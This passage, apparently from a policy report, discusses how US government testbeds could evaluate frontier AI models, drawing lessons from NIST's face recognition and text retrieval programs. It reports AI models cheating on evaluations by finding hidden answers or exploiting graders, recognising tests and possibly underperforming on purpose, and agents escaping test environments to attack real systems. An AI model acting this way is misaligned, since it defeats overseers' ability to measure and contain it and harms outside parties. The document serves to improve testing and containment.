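Supporters can also argue that the laboratories would provide continuity. Contractors employ most of the laboratories' scientists, so a new Energy Secretary cannot replace them as easily as the Commerce Department replaced the Center's directors in 2026. NNSA's work with Anthropic continued through the change of administration in 2025. But the February order applied to every agency, so moving the tests to a laboratory would not protect them from a dispute between a president and a developer.

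One objection is that the laboratories also build AI and depend on the companies whose models they would test. The Senate bill would have made the same Secretary responsible for both developing leading models and assessing their risks. Under the Genesis Mission, the department has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, which both have testing agreements with the Center. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that about 15,000 laboratory scientists would get access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. One of the models was to run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

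These ties have some benefits for testing, because scientists who use a model every day will notice weaknesses that an occasional tester would miss. The pressure is more likely to affect senior officials, who may not want to announce that a partner's product is dangerous while asking that partner for money or computers. A law could reduce the conflict by having the testers report to someone who does not manage the partnerships. NNSA would be a natural choice for nuclear risks because it is already separate from the Office of Science.

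Secrecy is a harder problem. Nobody should publish a list of questions that gets a model to explain weapon design, and even from a statement that one model gave useful help, people would learn which model to try. Still, NNSA's list for Anthropic shows that specialists can turn secret findings into something a company can use. A sponsor could require a short public notice of each test, with the model's name and the test date. If the testers found a serious problem, the sponsor could disclose that in the notice once the developer had fixed it. Readers could not check the result, but they would know that the test had taken place.

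The objection most likely to matter in practice is that testing competes with the laboratories' scientific work. The 2024 memorandum does not guarantee any computer time for testing, while the Genesis Mission has deadlines and the President's attention. A laboratory director whose supercomputer is fully booked will probably put the mission first. The Senate bill would have had the same problem, because it required the department to evaluate risks but set aside no money for it. A new version could reserve part of the budget and some computer time for testing, as the 2024 bill originally reserved a tenth of its money for education and training.

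## Building and running a testbed

The bills name the agencies that would build testbeds and set deadlines, but leave most of the design to those agencies. The staff need computers, which are the easier part, as well as tasks that reveal what a model can do and a way to keep a capable AI agent inside the test environment.

### Equipment and space

A testbed needs processors to run the model and more processors to run the environment it works in. If testers work remotely, the model can run on the developer's servers. If they download it, they need their own chips, and the largest models need many expensive ones. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in May that NIST's testers had less computing power and fewer technical staff than the big technology companies, as Gold reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their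 AI models* (2026).

The test setting depends on the threat. For cyberattacks, testers build a cyber range, a simulated company network with its own servers, user accounts and deliberate weaknesses. The range should have no internet connection, or only one that the staff control and watch. For classified questions, the testbed needs rooms that the government has approved for classified work, with computers not linked to ordinary networks.

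Some biological questions need a laboratory, because instructions that look right to an expert may not work in practice. Testers could have one group of volunteers carry out a harmless procedure with a model's help and another group do it with only a search engine. A trial like this takes trained supervisors, a safety review and probably months, so a testbed would do better to borrow university laboratory space than to build its own.

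NIST has begun to write guidance on securing AI data centers. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft says that the operator of a shared data center, the organizations that use its computers and the owners of the models share responsibility for security. If a government testbed rented space in such a center, its agreement with a developer should specify who protects the model weights.

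### People and rules

A task writer has to turn a concern, such as the theft of a company's data, into a problem with a clear end point and no easy shortcut. Other people should try to solve the task and grade the results, because its writer tends to see only the intended solution. For weapons questions, the writers and graders may all need security clearances, which makes it harder to find enough people to check the work.

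Federal law bars government employees from official work that would affect their own finances. Contractors' employees, including most staff at the national laboratories, are instead subject to the terms of their employers' contracts with the government. A testbed with staff from both groups should therefore apply one rule to everyone. The rule should cover job offers as well as shares, because AI companies recruit from the same small group of experts as the testbed.

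Rules for handling models should specify who may run a model without its safeguards, where staff keep its outputs, and when they delete them. The outputs can be as sensitive as the model. For example, a complete record of a successful attack on a simulated network would help someone planning a real attack.

Staff should also record the exact version of the model, the task and the test software for every run. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argued that every evaluation should "leave a receipt", so that a tester who discovers a faulty configuration months later can tell which runs it affected. The evaluation company Irregular had this problem in 2026. Several customers had disclosed incidents, which Irregular traced to the same issue in one test scenario. A testbed shared by many agencies could spread a mistake in the same way. The Senate bill defines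 a testbed partly by whether its tests are replicable, and nobody can replicate a test without such records.

### From a threat to a task

In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance that divides an evaluation into three parts: setting the objective and choosing tests, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft covers only tests that a computer can run automatically (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also published a guide to good practice. The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for difficulties specific to testing agents, such as configuring the closed environment they work in.

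Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, initials the Center also used until 2025) built a cyber range to test whether a model could carry out a long attack on a company without human help. Its older tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, ask a model to exploit a weakness in one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a real attacker has to combine many such steps across several machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range, "The Last Ones", as a simulated 32-step attack that begins with exploring a corporate network and ends with taking it over.

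The design limits the conclusions. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether a model could break in from outside. The range also has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

The order of the steps matters too. AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", that involves industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so the test gave little evidence about whether the model could attack that equipment. Testers can avoid this by starting some runs partway through, at the section they care about most.

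### Comparing the model with people

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This human baseline helps readers judge the difficulty, because 32 steps could take an afternoon or a month. Timing several experts on the range would give a firmer baseline, but it would occupy skilled people for days, and testers would have to decide what level of expertise to require.

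AISI has timed people on more than a third of the tasks in its collection of shorter cyber challenges and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledged that the collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more and that few people have been timed on them. The human baseline is therefore weakest for the long tasks on which the best models differ most from older ones.

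Those six tasks have also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. If two models get full marks, the test cannot show which is more capable. A testbed therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks, and a law that funds only its construction would leave it with tests that soon become too easy. AISI is building ranges with active defenses, partly for this reason.

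### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail because the task is beyond it or because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. Testers call the effort to rule out the second explanation "elicitation". They give the model suitable software, let it try different approaches and allow it to process many tokens (words or parts of words).

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how much these choices matter. Its main experiment gave six models five sets of tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It raised the usual token limits by between ten and a thousand times, had the models summarize earlier work when they ran short of memory, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The models were told whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in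 the other.

Repeated answers helped on every set of tasks. Larger token limits helped a lot on some and less on others, and newer models usually scored higher than older ones when the limits were large. A testbed with fixed low limits could therefore miss some of the progress between models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report how performance changes with the amount of computing, instead of a single score.

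AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the results are a minimum. For its shorter tasks, AISI set the limit at 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high to compare, though it knows this understates what the models can do. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who confused the two limits could badly misjudge a model. An agency deciding whether a release is dangerous should give more weight to results at the high limit, since a foreign intelligence service can spend far more than a cautious tester.

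Test designers also need to consider how quickly to tell a model whether it has succeeded. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so it makes sense to tell a model when it succeeds in a cyber test. Someone trying to make a pathogen may not find out for weeks, so immediate feedback in a biology test would make the task easier than it is in reality.

### Repeating the test

Models do not give the same answer every time. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled, because both figures could easily have come out differently.

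Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of cases. The Wilson method, which works fairly well for small samples, gives about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one. The intervals overlap, so both versions could have had a true success rate of 45%. If they were equally capable and completed the range nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three completions about 37% of the time.

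More attempts would narrow the intervals. The table shows what would happen if the success rates stayed at 30% and 60%.

| Attempts by each version | Interval around 30% | Interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 50 | 19–44% | 46–72% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |

At 50 attempts each, the intervals would no longer overlap. Testers could make a useful comparison with somewhat fewer, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. About 40 attempts each would give them roughly a four in five chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many attempts, and 50 attempts at AISI's limit could use five billion tokens, so the running budget will often determine how certain testers can be.

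AISI had other evidence that the later version was better. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. The earlier version finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A count of full completions would have shown only three for the earlier version and none for Opus 4.6.

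The number of attempts also matters when a model never succeeds. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%, which would be very useful to an attacker who can easily try again. Fifty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 7%. Testers need many more runs to be reasonably confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to prove that it has one, which can take a single success.

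A hundred attempts on The Last Ones would measure very precisely how well a model attacks that range, but AISI would need more ranges with different weaknesses to learn about company networks in general. NIST's *New Report* announced guidance from the Center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on statistical models for evaluations, which could help testers describe such uncertainties. Sponsors who want comparable results could require every report from a federal testbed to state the number of runs and the interval.

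### Grading and reading the transcripts

Grading is simple when the task has a clear finish. On The Last Ones, AISI can check which of the 32 steps a model has completed. Other tasks need a specialist's judgment, or a second AI model that marks answers against a list of criteria. Specialists are expensive and sometimes disagree, while an AI grader can make the same mistake thousands of times. Testers should have people mark a sample of the same answers to see how often the AI grader is wrong.

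Even an automatic check depends on a rule about what counts as success. The nonprofit METR found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

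The model often cheated. In one case it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others its submissions exploited the test system to reveal how it would be graded. METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

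| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks in this case. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

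If a model exploits a loophole in a task, the best response is to close the loophole and run the task again, if the developer's schedule allows. Testers should also choose the grading rule before they see any results, so that nobody can pick the figure that suits a policy. In a cyber test, it is harder to distinguish exploiting a loophole from solving the task legitimately, because finding an unintended way into a system is part of the skill being tested.

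Testers can catch cheating only if they read the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations and is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that when an agent books a flight, a check of the final booking could show success even though the agent had made a serious mistake along the way. Long tasks produce more text than people can read, and the Center has warned that spot checks may miss rare behavior. CAISI, as the Center was then called, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Staff still need to check such a tool's findings, particularly if it uses a model from the same family as the one under test.

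Answers can also leak before a test begins. If a model's training data included the questions, a high score may reflect memory. Testers can withhold the material, as NIST does in the AI Technology Evaluation program (Defense One, 2026), but a model with internet access may still search for it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified which public test of web research it was taking. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the model then got around the test by using the research ability that the test was meant to measure.

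### Models that recognize a test

Claude's guess is an example of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They assembled 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five short questions about each record it saw. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

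The study shows that models can recognize many tests when asked to. It does not show how often they consider whether they are being tested without a prompt, or whether they behave differently when they do. A model might behave well because it believes someone is watching, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation matters. It might also hide an ability by deliberately performing poorly.

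The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The paper also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Because they trained the behavior deliberately, the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is. Their remedy requires access to the model's internals, which the Center's published agreements do not clearly provide.

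How much it matters that a model recognizes a test depends on what is being tested. If a model takes over AISI's simulated network without cheating, it clearly has that ability, whether or not it knows the network is fake. A failure is less informative, because the model may not have tried. In tests of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its operator, recognition casts doubt on both good and bad results. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

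Testbed staff can at least measure the problem. The software from Li and colleagues works with any test built on Inspect, AISI's widely used evaluation software, and shows how easily models identify that test. Staff could then rewrite the most obvious tasks or give their results less weight, but they would have to repeat this for each new generation of models.

### Reporting in time

A good report states which version of the model the testers examined, what access they had, how they drew out its abilities, and how they graded the results. It should also disclose who could change the text. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, according to METR. It warned readers not to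 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A careful report can still arrive too late to affect a release, or describe a version that the developer has since changed. After testing the later version of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that a new version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's view of what AI can do. An agreement should therefore require the developer to tell testers about significant changes and give them time for at least a short retest.

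Most of the time savings have to come from work done before the model arrives. Testers cannot build a 32-step range, measure how long experts take on it and fix its loopholes within the June executive order's 30-day maximum. If the range is ready, they could run it many times in parallel and give the developer early findings while they finish reading the transcripts. Congress could help by funding task design continuously, even when no developer has a model to test.

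### Keeping agents inside the test

People who test AI agents' cyber abilities give a capable agent tools for breaking into computers, sometimes after removing its safeguards. They therefore have to assume that the agent will try any way out of the test environment that they leave open. In 2026, agents got out of several test environments and reached real systems. SC Media described cases in which a supposedly isolated environment had internet access by mistake, and another in which agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

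Such failures can matter even when they are rare, because a busy testbed makes many runs. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000. Two of the affected organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a founder of the security company Mitiga, counted roughly 30 unauthorized actions that four developers had disclosed between July and October. Based on his own tally, he estimated that the total was likely above 80, and he said that about half the incidents had reached someone outside.

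Containment has to be part of the design from the start, because staff can't easily add it to a network that already has dozens of connections. The safest testbed has no route to the internet. If a task needs outside software, staff can copy it into the range beforehand. They should also make sure the names of made-up targets don't belong to anyone. In one of the 2026 cases, a made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

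Better containment can make a test less realistic. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test", so that nobody can register names under them, but these names give a model clear evidence that the test is artificial. Testers could register ordinary-looking names instead. An isolated network may also be evidence of a test where internet access would be expected. When testers have to choose between containment and realism, they should choose containment, because they can report that a result is doubtful but cannot undo a break-in to a hospital's computer systems.

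### The October practices

On 16 October 2026, the Center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices that address this danger. They cover actions that agents take without instruction and that break the limits their operators set. The table draws on the accounts in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Stage | Subjects of the practices | What operators should do |
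|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Give agents only the access a task needs, use disposable machines, permit only listed network connections, hold drills, and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run |
| Detect | Monitoring; protection of the monitors | Watch the agent, its software, the computers and the network; plant "canaries", decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; try to defeat the monitors |
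| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Keep logs that agents cannot alter, stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, and cancel any passwords or keys they obtained |
| Recover | Containment before restart | Rebuild from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Warn the owners of affected systems, meet legal reporting duties, share details with the Center and the NSA, and publish what is appropriate |

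The agencies sensibly tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. They also recommend outside auditors, who may spot an open connection that the network's builders no longer notice.

Some of the advice is difficult for a government testbed to follow alone. Operators should preserve the model's weights as evidence as far as an investigation requires, but testers who connect remotely do not have them, so the developer would have to agree in advance to save the tested version. Operators should also pause similar agents, some of which may be running at the company or at another laboratory. An agreement could name a person at each site with the authority to stop a run at any hour.

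The definition of an incident also leaves a gap. An action counts only if the agent was not instructed to take it, and the agencies count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. Suppose testers tell a model to attack an imaginary company and it attacks a real one with the same name. Lawyers could argue about whether the model followed its instructions, but the attack would harm the real company either way. A testbed should report any contact with an outside system, whatever the cause.

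The TechRadar contributor objected that the agencies had written for the organizations running tests and neglected the victims. His company sells security services, but he has a point about monitoring. He noted that the practices cover an agent's software and network but not the accounts and access keys it acts through, and that the owner of an affected system has logs the agent did not write. He also listed cases in which developers took months to notify an affected party or confirm a breach. The practices include notifying victims, but nothing compels operators to do it quickly.

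NIST plans to continue this work by updating its main guide to handling computer security incidents and studying how to improve monitoring and logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A bill that copied the ten practices into law would soon be out of date. Congress could instead require federal testbeds to follow the current version or explain in writing why they had not, and give them a fixed number of days to tell outsiders that an agent had entered their systems.

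## Learning from NIST's older technology evaluations

NIST tested companies' technology for decades before it began testing frontier models, and it could never require anyone to take part. Its best-known test covers face recognition software. Developers send their software to NIST, let it publish the results under their names, and submit new versions when they think they can do better. An AI testbed could copy several of the test's rules, although frontier models lack some of the features that make face recognition easy to test.

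### How the face recognition test works

Face recognition software has two main uses. One-to-one verification compares two photos to check whether they show the same person, as a phone does before it unlocks. One-to-many identification searches a database for faces that resemble a photo, as when police look for a suspect.

Five companies took part in the first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* reports that by a later round, more than 300 developers had submitted 1,014 algorithms. Each developer first signs a contract, such as NIST's 2021 *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* for one-to-many software. The developer then sends encrypted, ready-to-run software, which NIST tests on its own computers in order of arrival.

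Developers never see the photos NIST uses to test their face recognition algorithms. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that the main collection for the one-to-many test held 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. NIST also produced a separate report card for each algorithm.

NIST accepts no anonymous entries and publishes every result with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't hide a bad score. In return, NIST protects the software as confidential business information and uses it only for the agreed test. Companies may advertise their results if they state that NIST does not endorse the product. NIST's agreement with developers rests on its general statutory powers, so Congress did not need to pass a law for this test.

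Companies accept these terms largely because a good ranking helps them sell. ROC (2025), a face recognition company, promoted itself as the top American vendor in the test. Even a middling rank can be good publicity. When Entrust's software rose from 289th to 178th in one category in January 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update ran an article titled *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

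NIST scores one-to-one software mainly by two error rates. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it declares a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to match.

Suppose NIST tests software on 100,000 pairs of different people and the software accepts 10 of them as matches. Its false match rate is 0.01%. If it also rejects 20 of 1,000 pairs that show the same person, its false non-match rate is 2%. With a higher threshold for a match, it might accept only one wrong pair but reject 50 right ones. NIST reports both rates because a company could make either one look good by letting the other get worse.

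### The demographic study of 2019

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) examined whether these errors fell equally on different groups of people. The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, drawn from American mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, the researchers used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

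False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the example above, a hundredfold increase would mean 1,000 wrong acceptances instead of 10. False non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

With the immigration application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. With the mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. False matches were also more common among children and old people than among middle-aged adults.

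The algorithms varied widely. Several from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces in a developer's training data matter, though the researchers did not test for causes. Some one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NIST did not average results across algorithms, because a buyer normally uses only one.

The researchers also used the same threshold for every group, as real operators do. Most academic studies had compared groups at the same false match rate, which in effect gave each group its own threshold and hid the largest difference NIST found.

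Some coverage missed these distinctions. Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* had a subheading that described some algorithms as "up to 100 times better at identifying white faces". The hundredfold gap was in how often software mistook two different people for the same person. Software with such a gap can still recognize the right person almost as often in every group.

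### Amazon's absence

Amazon sold its Rekognition face recognition service to American police but did not submit it to NIST. In early 2019, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that Rekognition ran on many cloud servers and databases, and that nobody could download it for testing elsewhere. AWS offered to help NIST test the service online.

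NIST gave a similar explanation. Craig Watson, a manager there, said that Amazon's cloud software did not work with the agency's procedures and that the two were discussing future tests, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*. Criminal Legal News' *Government Study Finds Facial Recognition Sorely Lacking Accuracy* said, less charitably, that Amazon chose not to take part. Amazon's technical reason was genuine, but Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud and did take part. Amazon could probably have submitted a stand-alone algorithm, though the score might not have matched its product's performance.

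Outsiders tested Amazon's cloud service, Rekognition, anyway. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Rekognition had matched 28 members of Congress with photos of people accused of crimes, and Amazon replied that the group had used it incorrectly. When researchers linked to MIT found that Rekognition often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women, Amazon Web Services objected that they had tested an old version and had not disclosed their confidence threshold. It also said that guessing gender is a different task from recognizing a face, a distinction NIST's researchers also made.

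AWS cited its own test, in which Rekognition compared photos of politicians with a million other faces and made no false matches at the recommended setting. Nobody could compare that result with other companies' scores, because AWS had chosen the photos and the method. If AWS had entered NIST's test, people would have argued about one set of results instead of about how each party ran its own test.

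### How buyers and legislators used the results

Campaigners took the study as evidence for stopping government use of the technology. The digital rights group Fight for the Future cited it in calling on Congress to pass a ban (Common Dreams, 2019). Companies also found support in the study. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasized that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups and claimed that important federal programs already used them. NIST's finding of undetectable differences applied only to false positives from some one-to-many algorithms.

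Congress did not pass a ban. NIST had not recommended one or set a passing score, and its researchers noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable.

Some states filled part of the gap. In 2020 Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, required companies supplying face recognition to state and local agencies to offer an interface or other technical means for independent testing. This dealt directly with the problem of cloud software. Virginia went further in 2022 by limiting its police to algorithms that NIST has tested and that correctly match at least 98% of the time on relevant photos. The 98% minimum limits false non-matches but not false matches, which were the bigger problem in 2019. The law also requires "minimal" variation between groups but sets no number.

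NIST advised buyers of facial recognition software to start with its published results and then test the algorithm on their own photos. A border agency with poor lighting may get different results from a police department with good mugshots. NIST's test also doesn't cover how people use the software. Patrick Grother, who led NIST's studies, has said that they measure how algorithms respond to particular images and do not cover discriminatory use, according to IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*.

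### The test today

In 2023 NIST split the program into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which concerns identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation. Virginia had written the program's old name into law a year earlier. Both evaluations run continuously, and each developer can submit a new entry every four months in the main categories.

The program now covers more than matching two portraits. NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* lists tests for telling twins apart, estimating age, and detecting "morphs", images that blend two people's faces so both can use one passport. Because NIST already had the photos, computers and participants, it could respond quickly when people began wearing masks in 2020. By that November it had published results for 152 algorithms on masked faces, including 65 submitted since mid-March, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

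New developers still enter NIST's face recognition tests. Iris ID and Vietnam's FPT Telecom joined the one-to-one rankings in March 2026, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported. NIST has decided to set a minimum accuracy for entering the one-to-many test, according to Biometric Update. The minimum saves computer time, but it could remove the weakest products from the public record while companies continue to sell them.

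NIST applies much the same method to other technologies. In NIST's *IREX 10*, developers submit iris recognition software, which NIST tests on withheld data. NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* describes a program that ranked software for finding 37 kinds of activity in long video recordings, such as security camera footage.

### How a shared test changed text search

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has had more influence on research than on purchasing. When it began in 1992, with support from the Defense Department's research agency, academics mostly tested search software on a few thousand documents. NIST gave them several hundred thousand, along with a common set of search requests. Each team ran its own software and sent back a ranked list of documents.

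Because NIST could not pay people to read every document for every request, it pooled the documents near the top of each team's list and had assessors decide which were relevant. Assessors often disagree about relevance, but NIST researchers later found that using a different assessor changed the systems' scores much more than their ranking.

Teams then met to compare methods. City University London did well in 1994 with BM25, a formula for weighting the words in a search. Other teams adopted it, and search software still uses it. Cornell University ran successive versions of its system on the same tasks and found that its effectiveness roughly doubled during the 1990s. Faster computers helped, but without common tasks researchers would have struggled to tell which methods were worth copying.

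Companies also had a different incentive to join TREC than to join the face recognition test. TREC barred participants from using their results in advertising, so companies joined mainly for the data and the research.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST brought this tradition to general AI models on 27 July 2026, when it announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE separately from the Center's national security tests. The first three tests measure performance on ordinary scientific and public safety tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis".

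| Subject | What the model must do | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Judge whether an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Squared difference from experts' labels |
| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants correctly describes an image of DNA data | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of missed events and false alarms |

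Data providers give NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on their problem. Model providers submit models and learn how these compare with others. This arrangement could help meet a testbed's constant need for new tasks, because a hospital or factory can contribute one without publishing its data or running the test itself.

NIST keeps the test data in an isolated environment. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. Anyone who accepts the rules and has a model that works with NIST's software interface may enter. NIST's *AITE Overview* says NIST will post the results of every submitted system with the submitter's name.

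The road map from NIST (2026) allows a "very limited number" of additional tests and models in the first of the program's four phases and hundreds of tests eventually, but it sets no dates for the phases. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only "Example Model 1", an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025.

The example model did badly in genomics, with an average error rate of 0.56. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.50 under the scoring rule in the genomics specification from NIST (2026). The example model may have done no better on the quantum test, where it scored 0.27 (lower is better). If NIST averages the squared errors in the usual way, a model that rated all three possibilities equally likely would score at most 0.22.

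The public safety score depends a lot on the choice of formula. In its specification for that test, NIST (2026) weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency and assumes that 1% of cases are emergencies. The score is therefore the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66, yet the example model scored 0.07, so either it raised no false alarms or NIST used different weights. The published weights seem backward for an emergency service, since a missed emergency could be fatal while a false alarm only takes up some of a dispatcher's time. Because NIST published the formula, outsiders can point this out before anyone relies on the rankings.

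NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST's separate draft guidance from August encourages organizations to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A buyer can combine the two approaches by using scores from common tests to choose a few candidates, then testing those on its own work.

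### What frontier testing can borrow

| Feature | Face recognition | AITE | The Center's frontier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that sign the agreement | Anyone who accepts the rules | Developers with agreements; the Center can also test models that anyone can download |
| Where the system runs | NIST's computers | NIST's isolated environment | Often the developer's servers |
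| Correct answer | Known identity | Known label | Clear for some tasks, disputed for others |
| Publication | Every result, by name | Every result, by name | Optional |

NIST runs a developer's face recognition software only after the developer consents to publication. The Center could adopt the same rule without any new power. H.R. 9363 would let a company withhold consent to publishing some details after seeing its results. A testing agreement could instead settle in advance what the Center will publish, and let developers withdraw only before they grant access. Some developers would refuse to sign, but those that signed could not block publication of a bad result.

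Common scoring is also worth copying, though the Center would have to standardize more than a threshold. Scores can be compared fairly only if the models have the same tools, number of attempts and computing allowance. A developer that thinks these conditions hold its model back could ask for an additional run with its own setup, which the Center would report separately.

Publishing results under developers' names influences what they try to improve. Starting in 2017, NIST gave developers of one-to-one software data on demographic differences, hoping they would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers' main incentive was still to reduce false non-matches overall, and planned new reporting that would push developers toward equal false match rates. The Center should expect similar behavior. If its main table ranks models by capability, developers will work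 on capability before resistance to jailbreaks.

Developers' incentives help the Center less when it tests for dangerous abilities. A face recognition company wants the highest score, so NIST can rely on it to send its best software. A developer whose model might help someone make weapons has a reason to send a weaker version, or to say nothing when poor test software holds the model back. The Center therefore has to draw out the model's full ability itself.

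### Where the comparison breaks down

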